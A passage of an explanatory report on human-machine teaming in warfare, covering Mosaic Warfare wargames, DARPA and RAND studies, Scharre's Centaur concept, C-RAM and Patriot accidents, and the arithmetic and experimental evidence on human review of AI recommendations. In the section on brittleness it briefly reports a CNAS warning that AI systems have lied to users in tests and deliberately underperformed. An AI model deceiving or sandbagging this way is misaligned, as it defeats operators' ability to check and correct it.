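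Jensen and Paschkewitz describe two other series of games in which people played both sides. In the first, students from Marine Corps University played twelve games in which an outnumbered US force had to delay an enemy brigade until help arrived. The US force was a Marine battalion with some aircraft in the first six games, and a mosaic force of comparable combat power, half of it uncrewed, in the other six. With the mosaic force, different players separately arrived at a similar tactic of surrounding the enemy with drones that attacked in waves. Each time, the enemy lost key equipment and broke up into smaller groups with weaker links between them.

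The results were more mixed in the second series, a tournament of thirty one-hour games in a simulated city. Each team of two to five officers commanded a company and had to manage drones, jamming and its own radio emissions, which tended to overwhelm the players. Even a simplified display of radio signals was often too much for most of them. Teams that could not use the mosaic force effectively returned to conventional tactics and took heavy losses fighting for individual buildings. The teams that used it best usually included a specialist in communications or electronic warfare. This is a concern for a concept that relies on junior officers without staffs, although better planning software might take over some of the work.

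The tournament also exposed a problem with deception. Several teams prepared careful decoys and feints with false radio signals, but these depended on an enemy who noticed the signals, understood them, and reported them accurately. Mosaic Warfare aims to disrupt how an enemy makes sense of the battlefield, but a less attentive enemy may be harder to mislead than a skilled one. Teams had the most success with a simpler deception, copying the radio traffic of their own headquarters so that the enemy could not tell which headquarters was real.

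Both authors had a stake in the concept, and Paschkewitz also led the DARPA programme whose planning tools the tournament used. The article gives no table of wins and losses.

### What RAND's models and case studies add

DARPA also commissioned several studies from RAND, an American research organisation. One of them, *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021), used a standard problem from game theory. In the game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and the larger force wins each battlefield.

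A hypothetical example shows why small units can help. Two sides each have a total strength of 6 and compete for three battlefields. One has two large units of strength 3, so it must leave at least one battlefield empty. The other has six units of strength 1 and sends 4 to one battlefield, chosen at random, and 1 to each of the others. If the large units go to separate battlefields, the small-unit side wins two of the three unless its group of 4 lands on the empty one, so it wins a majority two times out of three. If the large units stay together, the small-unit side wins a majority every time.

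Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the forces grow. In the invented case, a side with twenty large units instead of two could divide them almost as finely as its opponent. But the advantage lasts at any size if the forces have several capabilities whose usefulness differs between battlefields, as when jammers are needed on one and missiles on another. It also persists despite random breakdowns. These results support dividing a force into small, varied units, but they do not show that a commander could work out a good division during a battle.

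RAND researchers also built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate units each follow their own rules. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* explores what happens when planners split capabilities among more units, mix different types and combine them at short notice. In *Distributed Kill Chains*, O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons write that this modelling confirmed their expectation that mosaic forces would be difficult to control.

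*Distributed Kill Chains* compares Mosaic Warfare with the human immune system and with a US Navy project. The immune system can lose many cells and keep working, partly because it has so many. Each T cell, a type of white blood cell, recognises only one marker, so the body needs a vast number to cover all possible threats. By analogy, a mosaic force might be hard to destroy but wasteful. It might also attack its own side, as the immune system does in autoimmune disease. *Distributed Kill Chains* acknowledges that the comparison fits the defence of a base better than an attack far from home, because the immune system's cells are already where the body needs them.

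The Navy project, Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air (NIFC-CA), is closer to a real trial. It lets a ship shoot down a cruise missile beyond its horizon, using tracking data from an aircraft. The Navy set it up in 2002 as a small project to connect systems that other programmes paid for, with about $35 million a year for integration and testing. This arrangement helped the project survive when the Pentagon cancelled one of those systems, an airborne radar called JLENS. The engineers also treated failed tests as a chance to learn. Even so, NIFC-CA took thirteen years to reach a carrier group, partly because some components were still in development.

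NIFC-CA's engineers could define each kill chain in advance and test it thoroughly, but a mosaic force makes new chains during a mission. In the earlier example, even a small force had 144 possible chains for a single target. O'Donoughue and colleagues call developing tests for the AI involved "a monumental task", and suggest that the military may have to accept some unexpected behaviour and find ways to limit the risk. They also suggest that early versions may need to leave the decision to use weapons to crewed units.

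The report includes a 2018 DARPA plan with four stages, from fixed kill chains to full Mosaic Warfare. The only challenge listed for the last stage is that human decision-makers limit the scale. An armed force that wants a larger or faster mosaic will therefore be tempted to reduce the time people spend on each plan, leaving them less time to check it.

### DARPA's tools in exercises and service

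Two DARPA programmes tested parts of the concept with real equipment. The first, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), recommended weapons and sensors to an air commander in the 2020 exercise described in the previous section. The second produced STITCHES, software that translates data between systems not designed to work together.

STITCHES connects old and new equipment that use many different data formats. If every pair of systems needed its own translator, 10 systems would need 45 translators and 40 systems would need 780. According to DARPA, STITCHES writes the connecting software automatically, without changing the systems or requiring a common standard. It carried the automated messages in the 2020 exercise. Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training* describes an earlier series of flight tests in California that used STITCHES to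 pass data between a ground station and several aircraft.

The US Air Force then adopted STITCHES, which Defense Daily reported had become an Air Force programme and a fielded system after a demonstration in July 2021. The service's chief architect, Preston Dunlap, compared it to Google Translate, except that each translation is needed only once. Reilly (2021), in *STITCHES transition to 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing*, reported that by November it had moved to an Air Force unit that specialises in electronic warfare. The unit's commander thought the transfer might offer a way across the "valley of death", where many military prototypes run out of money before entering service. Carkhuff, in *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*, describes a later flight test of STITCHES at an Air Force base in Arizona.

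This is good evidence for one assumption in the CSBA wargames, that mismatched units could exchange data, and it does not depend on how well a commander judges a plan. There is less evidence for ACK, which does affect that judgement. DARPA was still investigating how buyers and sellers in its marketplace should express their requests and offers, how much bandwidth the exchange would use and how large a marketplace could grow. BAE Systems won a contract in August 2021 for a second phase of development. Shephard Media quotes its aim as "semi-autonomous, multi-domain mission planning", which does not specify how much of the planning a person would do.

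### Supply, cost and the case for large aircraft

The CSBA wargames did not test several of the hardest practical problems. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary systems did not yet exist. They assumed that larger ships and aircraft could carry small units forward, or that these units were already in place, and they treated the units as expendable once deployed. Conventional units could largely rely on their own supplies, because each scenario lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles (about 560 kilometres). In a war over Taiwan, US forces might have to operate from Guam, roughly 2,700 kilometres away. For longer campaigns, Clark and colleagues suggest using methods from commercial supply chains, such as predicting demand and spreading stocks among many sites, but they did not test these methods.

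Buying such a force is another obstacle. In *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) ran a game in which players tried to buy one, first under the Pentagon's existing rules and then under a new office with more central power. They concluded that the Pentagon could already buy individual mosaic systems quickly. But its fast purchasing routes are mostly exceptions to normal procedure and probably could not handle a whole force. The central office made it easier to make unpopular decisions, but new equipment could then arrive faster than the services could train people to use and maintain it.

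The Mitchell Institute's *Scale, Scope, Speed* (2023) argues that advanced combat aircraft will remain crucial in the near to medium term because each can find and strike a target by itself, even when communication links fail. A drone that carries only a sensor needs another unit to fire. The wargames included jamming but assumed that at least one unit in a mosaic force could contact its commander from time to time.

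Advocates of Mosaic Warfare can reply that the 2020 study kept most of the existing force. The Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, also wants the Air Force to move in the long run towards large numbers of distributed units that would be harder to defeat. The dispute is mainly about how soon small units can take over work that crewed fighters do now, and how much to rely on the links between units.

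### What remains of the concept

The Hudson Institute study discussed in the previous section argues that the Pentagon should put most new money into tools that help commanders decide, since it already spends heavily on making communications resilient. The study includes no new test of the concept, but it warns against always choosing the plan that looks most likely to succeed. The players who focused on the figure of merit may have been developing that habit.

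The study finds parts of the concept in the Pentagon's project to connect the armed services, by then called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Some of the project's tools were beginning to assemble kill chains for a mission, but they were meant to deliver strikes efficiently rather than keep a commander's options open. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, also required engineers to define its components and their connections in advance, whereas a full mosaic force would decide much of this during the fight.

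The parts of Mosaic Warfare that reached the services did so under other names. In 2020 DARPA still presented ACK and STITCHES as part of its "Mosaic Warfare strategy", but the Air Force demonstrated them as part of its battle management system and then took over STITCHES as a separate tool. In 2023 the Mitchell Institute described the Air Force's direction as a "family-of-systems approach", and Galey's 2026 argument for delegating command is based on existing Air Force doctrine. The reports of STITCHES entering service date from 2021, so they don't show how widely units use it in 2026. They also concern only a tool for connecting equipment, and are not evidence that any US force has adopted the whole process of task orders, bids and machine-generated plans tested in the wargames.

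## How Centaur Warfighting divides work between human and machine

In Mosaic Warfare, people and software divide the work of planning for a whole force, while Centaur Warfighting starts from the much smaller decision to fire at a particular target. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, makes the same case as Scharre's article "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation" (*Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*, Volume 30, Number 1, 2016) and works through the examples in detail.

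The report is about safety and leaves aside legal and moral responsibility. Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon would work properly most of the time and could be used lawfully in some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. He asks what happens on the rare occasions when such a weapon goes wrong, and how much it helps to have a person involved.

### What Scharre took from chess

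Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he started advanced chess, in which a person and a program play together on one side. Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005, allowed teams with any combination of people and programs.

Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, urged armed forces to learn from advanced chess, because he thought human-machine teams played better than people or machines alone. In the CNAS report he described how such a team works. The program analyses possible moves and points out threats and opportunities that the player has missed, which prevents blunders. The player sets the strategy, steers the program towards the most promising lines, decides what to do when several programs give conflicting results, and chooses the final move.

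Scharre qualified this in a footnote, writing that when a chess player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to grow as computers improved, until people added nothing no matter how long they had. (A later section covers how chess teams compare with today's programs.) He compared an attack with many missiles at once to a very fast game, in which human operators cannot keep up.

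Chess doesn't test much of what Scharre wants people to do. Players don't have to judge whether a capture is justified, and the program doesn't mistake its own side's pieces for the enemy's. At most, the chess teams showed that a person with enough time could improve a machine's choices. They did not show that a person can, within a few seconds, catch a malfunctioning weapon or make a sound moral judgement.

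### Why machines need people and people need machines

Scharre argues that machines are faster, more precise and more consistent than people at tasks their designers foresaw, but "brittle", meaning that they fail, often badly, in situations outside their programming. People, he argues, are slower and make more routine mistakes, but they can adapt to new situations and use common sense. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect an enemy trick, while a machine without that common sense may carry out the order.

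Scharre's example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false. Scharre writes that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

Rare failures matter because a weapon may have many chances to fail. Scharre imagines a weapon that testers have shown to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces at each encounter. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the possible encounters between friendly forces and the Patriot air-defence system in the millions. At two million encounters, the expected number of such accidents would be 200. Weapons of the same type may also share a fault, so many of them could fail at once, and an enemy who discovers the fault can trigger it deliberately.

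The premise about brittleness needs rechecking for each new system. In his 2015 essay, Scharre made an exception for major advances in methods such as neural networks, and these have progressed a great deal since. But more flexible software can fail in other ways. CNAS (2026) warns that AI systems have lied to users in tests and deliberately underperformed. An operator who knows only what the software reports would struggle to notice this.

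### The three human roles

Scharre identifies three roles that people play when they select and attack targets. As an essential operator, a person does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. As a moral agent, a person judges whether using force is right in a particular case, for example whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As a fail-safe, a person can step in if the weapon starts to go wrong or the situation changes.

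He also gives two general requirements for controlling an autonomous system. The operator has to be able to predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and has to be able to correct it. Applied to the three roles, they come to roughly this:

| Role | What the person must know | How much time they need | What they must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential operator | Where the target is and how to guide the weapon | The whole attack, up to impact | The attack, by steering the weapon elsewhere |
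| Moral agent | What the target is, who is near it and why it matters | Enough to weigh the gain against the harm | This attack, before it does harm |
| Fail-safe | How the weapon should behave, how it can fail and what it is doing now | Less than the weapon takes to do further damage | This attack and any that would follow |

One person may play all three roles at once, as in Scharre's example from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15Es went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. An officer on board steered their weapon by remote control, using its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. When the crew reviewed the tape, they found a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing they could positively identify as a radar.

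The officer was an essential operator because the weapon needed steering, a moral agent because he judged that the target did not justify hitting a church, and a fail-safe because he called off an attack that was based on a mistaken picture of the target. He had about nine seconds to decide after the picture became clearer. It probably helped that he was already watching the camera and steering.

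Automation can separate these roles. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, but if the crew can see the target area just before impact and still call off the bomb, they remain moral agents and fail-safes. Scharre compares this to a life-support machine, which keeps a patient alive while people decide whether to continue the treatment. He also compares it to an airliner, where the autopilot does most of the flying and the pilots are there largely in case it fails.

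Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's role in many weapons, often with better results, but thinks the other two roles will be much harder to automate. He concedes in a footnote that the pressures that lead armed forces to automate the first role, such as lack of time, may also make the other two harder for people to perform. Someone who only waits for a fault has less to do than the officer over Serbia, and may take longer to see what is happening.

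Scharre's case for the moral agent draws partly on his time as a soldier. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand* reported a lecture in which he described an encounter with a little girl. He believed that a robot programmed to follow the rules of war would have fired at her, and he asked how anyone could design a robot to distinguish what is legal from what is right. The example suggests that a machine could obey the law perfectly and still need a person beside it. It also assumes that the person would behave better than the law requires, though Scharre acknowledges that people commit atrocities too.

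Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give a different list of functions that people must perform for control of a weapon to be meaningful. They keep the fail-safe and the moral agent, leave out the essential operator and add accountability, so that somebody answers for what the weapon does. Their fail-safe is meant to prevent breaches of the laws of war, whereas Scharre's deals with any dangerous failure, including an attack on friendly forces.

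### C-RAM, the main example

Scharre's model of a centaur is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a fast-firing gun that protects American bases by shooting down incoming rockets and shells. Its radars automatically find and track the incoming rounds. Since many of the bases are airfields, the software also works out a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, an area the gun must not fire into.

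Before each engagement, a human operator verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. The operator does not aim, and the machine tracks and destroys the target. In Scharre's terms, the machine has taken over the role of essential operator, and a person remains as the fail-safe.

People and software therefore share the job of avoiding friendly aircraft. Scharre says that the software tracks these aircraft more precisely and reliably than people could, but he wants a person to check as well in case a situation arises that the software's designers did not foresee. The Army had recent experience of this when C-RAM was designed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a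 missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic signalling meant to identify friendly aircraft had also failed.

A similar mistake would presumably defeat C-RAM's automatic protection, since the software can draw a safe area only around an aircraft it recognises as friendly. An operator who looks only at the system's display will probably make the same mistake. Catching it requires information from another source, such as a call from the control tower or a list of expected flights.

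The Patriot accidents also show the limits of having a human in the loop, since both aircraft were lost despite one being there. CNAS says that automation contributed to the operators not understanding how the system worked. Scharre draws a more hopeful lesson. After each accident the operators quickly regained control and halted the system, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Nobody can test that directly, but it is plausible because Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

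Scharre claims that the main safety benefit of a human in the loop is that it helps contain failures. If C-RAM has to wait for approval before each shot, a fault in one engagement does not automatically carry over into the next. He draws on normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off the next. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. In war, each side has to build its own circuit breaker, because there is no regulator who can impose a pause on everyone, as there is for stock exchanges.

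C-RAM is a fairly easy case for Scharre's argument because a mortar shell has no people inside it, so the operator seldom faces a choice like the one over the church in Serbia. We can therefore learn little from it about how well people can act as moral agents when operating a highly automated weapon. Scharre's account of the operator's job relies on a quotation from one C-RAM operator, and he gives no figures for how often operators have refused to fire or how often they were right to refuse. Critics have also argued that the operator of such a weapon really serves the machine, a claim that a later section examines.

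### When a human only supervises

According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons similar to C-RAM that can also fire without waiting for approval, which puts the operator on the loop. Armed forces want this option because rockets in a large attack could arrive faster than anyone could approve the shots.

Scharre calls the harm that a system could do before someone corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. Suppose a supervised gun attacks a new target every 5 seconds, and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice that it is attacking the wrong targets and switch it off. By then it will have made about six wrong attacks. With the operator in the loop, the gun waits for approval before each shot, so an operator who suspects a fault can withhold approval while checking. But an operator who approves every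 request within 5 seconds, without checking, will still allow about six wrong attacks in half a minute.

Several limits have made supervised weapons less dangerous in practice. Armed forces have used them to defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles, and have aimed them at objects rather than people. The operators are close enough to disable the weapon physically, and they control it through cables, which radio jamming does not affect. A remote operator would have to rely on software to stop the weapon. An enemy who hacked that software could make the weapon fire at the wrong targets and block the order to stop.

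### Time, communications and training

How much time a person has to decide depends heavily on the target. Against a missile like the one in Work's Mach 6 example, there may be none. Soldiers attacking on foot are so much slower that a defender loses very little by waiting for a person to approve each shot. Scharre therefore sees little military use for fully autonomous weapons against people. He also thinks many weapons could keep a human in the loop without much delay, because the person only has to approve the target. Homing missiles and torpedoes already steer themselves to it.

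However, if one side's autonomous weapons speed up the fighting, the other may have so little time that it must let its own weapons fire with only human supervision. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what people can manage, though this could take several decades. The chess footnote had already raised this possibility.

The other main condition is a working link to the weapon, since nobody can approve or stop an attack without one. Radio works poorly under water, and a capable enemy will try to jam it elsewhere. Scharre suggests putting human controllers in vehicles a little behind the uncrewed ones. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and carry limited data, but over a short distance they might be enough for a person to approve targets.

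Armed forces also have to decide in advance what an uncrewed vehicle may do if the link fails anyway. Scharre sets out three possible rules:

| Rule | Targets that a human has already approved | New targets | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | May attack | May not attack | Jamming and other non-lethal means only |
| Fail-dangerous | May attack | May not attack | Limited lethal force |
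| Fail-deadly | May attack | May attack | Lethal force |

"Fail-safe" here describes the vehicle's behaviour, not the human role with the same name. Under the fail-deadly rule, a centaur team becomes a fully autonomous weapon when the link breaks. Scharre thinks the middle rule might sometimes be justified but doubts that armed forces need fully autonomous weapons for attack. He also rejects cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example from a USB drive, and without the link the operators could not call the weapon back.

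A person with enough time and a good connection may still not do the job. Scharre blames the Patriot accidents partly on "unwarranted trust" in automation, and says that without proper training a human is in the loop "in name only". Operators need practice in using their own judgement, and their organisation must make clear that they are responsible for what the weapon does. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by a specialist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, is more pessimistic. Its author had become less optimistic about using highly automated weapons safely, and suggests that the technology may be easier to get right than the people and organisations that use it.

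This condition is hard to meet because serious failures are rare. An operator might approve hundreds of correct engagements without seeing a wrong one, and each approval makes the next feel more routine. Realistic training would have to include faults often enough for operators to expect them. The Kosovo example is an encouraging sign of what an attentive person can do in nine seconds, but it does not show how many people would do the same after months of uneventful watching.

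### What the concept leaves open

In his 2015 essay, Scharre wrote that one person could already, technically, pilot several aircraft at once, but that military culture was holding this back. He did not say how many machines one person can lead, and he left the best mix of human and machine to be found by experiment.

If each drone requests approval to attack once a minute and a proper check takes 15 seconds, one person can handle at most 60 ÷ 15 = 4 drones, with no time left for anything else. With eight drones, the person would have to halve the time spent on each check or leave half the requests unanswered. The real limit would be lower than four, because requests tend to arrive in bunches when a fight begins. The limit also depends on which decisions the person keeps, since a drone that only needs a new sector to search would require much less attention.

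Calling a team a centaur does not settle how closely the human checks each action, as Work's drone wingman showed. Scharre's own examples include people who approve every shot and people who only watch. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* remarks that exactly how the humans are in charge "remains open", and calls his reading of it generous. According to *Conscientious Centaurs*, most of the literature and plans for future operations embrace human-machine teaming. The idea's breadth may be one reason, since teaming is easier to agree on while nobody has to specify who decides what.

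There is also no general rule for disagreements between the operator and the software. In C-RAM, if the software proposes a shot and the operator refuses, the gun does not fire. It is less clear what happens when the software blocks a shot to protect a friendly aircraft, but the operator believes the aircraft has already landed and wants to destroy the rocket. Scharre calls the human and automatic checks "overlapping safeties", which suggests that either should be able to prevent a shot, but he does not say whether the operator may override the block. Letting either side stop the gun reduces the danger to friendly aircraft but increases the danger that a rocket gets through. Allowing the override would let the operator correct a mistaken block, but it would also put a person's judgement above the software's in the task that Scharre says the software does better.

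## When a human check improves the decision

An operator who can overrule software that is usually right will correct some of its mistakes and add some new ones. The check improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which becomes harder as the software gets better.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, and a person then accepts or reverses the answer. The machine is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly reverses a share *w* of its correct answers. The team is right if the machine was right and the person left the answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the person caught it:

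team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The review helps if this is greater than *a*, the machine's accuracy by itself. Subtracting *a* from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, which means that corrections outnumber new mistakes. Dividing both sides by *w* and by (1 − *a*) gives the condition:

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for each wrong one. A machine that is right 80 per cent of the time gives four, so the person must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent, the person must be more than nineteen times as likely.

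The table shows what happens to 10,000 recommendations when a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses one in twenty of its correct answers (*c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.05).

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

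This reviewer raises the weakest machine's accuracy by six percentage points and lowers the strongest machine's by more than four. The review makes no net difference to accuracy when the machine is right about 91 per cent of the time. In practice, *c* and *w* would change with the machine. A better machine probably makes errors that are harder to spot, which lowers *c*, but people may also reverse its decisions less often, which lowers *w*.

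### When a less accurate team is still the better choice

The model so far assumes all errors do equal harm. Suppose each error the reviewer catches would have done *k* times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds. Review then reduces total harm if *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*) ÷ *k*. For the machine with 95 per cent accuracy and the reviewer in the table, this holds if *k* is greater than 1.9, even though the review lowers accuracy.

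A reviewer can also check only the answers that could lead to the worse error. For example, an air-defence program might assess 1,000 aircraft and make 50 mistakes, marking 10 friendly aircraft for attack and letting 40 hostile ones pass. It also correctly marks 460 hostile aircraft. A person who reviews only the proposed attacks saves 8 of the 10 friendly aircraft but wrongly blocks 23 of the 460 correct attacks. Total mistakes rise from 50 to 65, but the number of friendly aircraft attacked falls from 10 to 2. The check is worth having if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least three times as bad as letting a hostile one through. That is probably true for a patrol over quiet territory, but it may not be for a battery protecting a crowded base from missiles, since one missile could kill many people.

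Accuracy in tests can also be a poor guide to accuracy in war. Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time in familiar conditions but only 60 per cent of the time when an enemy deceives it. The same reviewer lowers accuracy by 2.25 points in familiar conditions but raises it by 17 points, from 60 to 77 per cent, under deception. The review therefore improves average accuracy if deception affects more than about 12 per cent of the decisions. This example illustrates Scharre's argument for a human fail-safe, but it assumes that the deception does not also fool the reviewer.

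### How many reviewers a force needs

A person who takes 20 seconds to check a recommendation can check three a minute. If software produces 30 a minute, checking each one properly requires 10 reviewers working without a pause.

If there are only two reviewers, they can either spend four seconds on each recommendation or check six a minute properly and let the other 24 through. If they choose the six at random, they catch a tenth of the machine's errors, compared with half under full review, and wrongly reverse one in a hundred of its correct answers, compared with one in twenty. Accuracy for a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time then rises to only 81.2 per cent, compared with 86 per cent under full review.

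People checking the software's recommendations could do much better if it flagged the ones most likely to be wrong. To do that, the software must be able to detect when a recommendation is doubtful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, warns that machine-learning models can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from their training data. A model trained on pictures of one country may misread pictures of another without flagging anything unusual.

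### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

The largest body of evidence comes from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

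On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The teams beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two of them:

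| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the required ratio *c*/*w* was about 2.7 for each. People's actual ratio was higher than that on the bird task and lower on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

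These are averages over very different studies, and in almost all of them a person made the final decision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. This might be because newer AI was easier to work with.

A much larger update gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis and all about generative AI, which produces text or images. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second finding is much less certain because only 171 results included the AI working alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers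 at each stage.

Whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone matters only where an armed force could let the AI act alone. If law or policy requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with a person working without AI, and on average the AI helps.

### Why catching errors is only half the job

Medical studies show how the two sides of the inequality work with trained professionals. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven of them. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts published for two of the studies give these values:

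| | Knee scans | Colorectal video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone (*a*) | 80% | 73% |
| AI errors corrected (*c*) | 66% | 42% |
| Correct AI answers rejected (*w*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Ratio *c*/*w* | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Together | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did. But they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers, so their final results were worse than the AI's alone. The radiologists would still have scored higher than the endoscopists on a test that counted only how often reviewers caught errors.

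Clinicians working with AI did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that clinicians in those four studies lost more by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the AI too much. In the knee study, radiologists kept a wrong diagnosis against a correct AI answer 238 times, but gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer 21 times. The other three studies in which the AI was more accurate show the same pattern.

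### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias lowers *c*, because people who check too little miss the machine's errors. It can also lead people not to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, raises *w*, because people reject the machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, rejected its answer.

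In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to military advice from AI. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

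People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they are a better measure of reliance on the advice than of bias.

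Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of cases, against 9.0 per cent for the public. The estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when the analysis included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

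The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they knew about the source. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

However, the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The researchers classified 44.4 per cent of the cadets' cases and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of a correct recommendation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

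This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but the test was easier than real review in at least two ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many operators see the machine's assessment first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate, as a good military system should be. The players who readily accepted the control system's plans in the Mosaic Warfare games were closer to real review because they started from the machine's proposals.

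### What went wrong with the Patriot

The two Patriot accidents of 2003 killed three people. In the accident involving the British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on the CNAS report *Patriot Wars*. That is too little time to question the system's classification unless the operator already has a reason to doubt it.

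The Army then added a human step by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to bring them to ready status before they could fire. Before the second accident, the tactical director, who supervised the engagement, ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation. The order automatically triggered a launch. According to *Patriot Wars*, he either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

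The officer did not realise that he was making the final decision, so a slower or more sceptical one might still have made the second mistake. The safeguard introduced after the first accident also failed to prevent the second, which gives less reason to be reassured, as Scharre was, by how quickly the crews regained control.

Nobody can work out *c* or *w* from the two accidents, because there is no matching count of wrong engagements that operators stopped. The accidents therefore do not show that the Patriot would have been safer without people.

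### Chess engines and war

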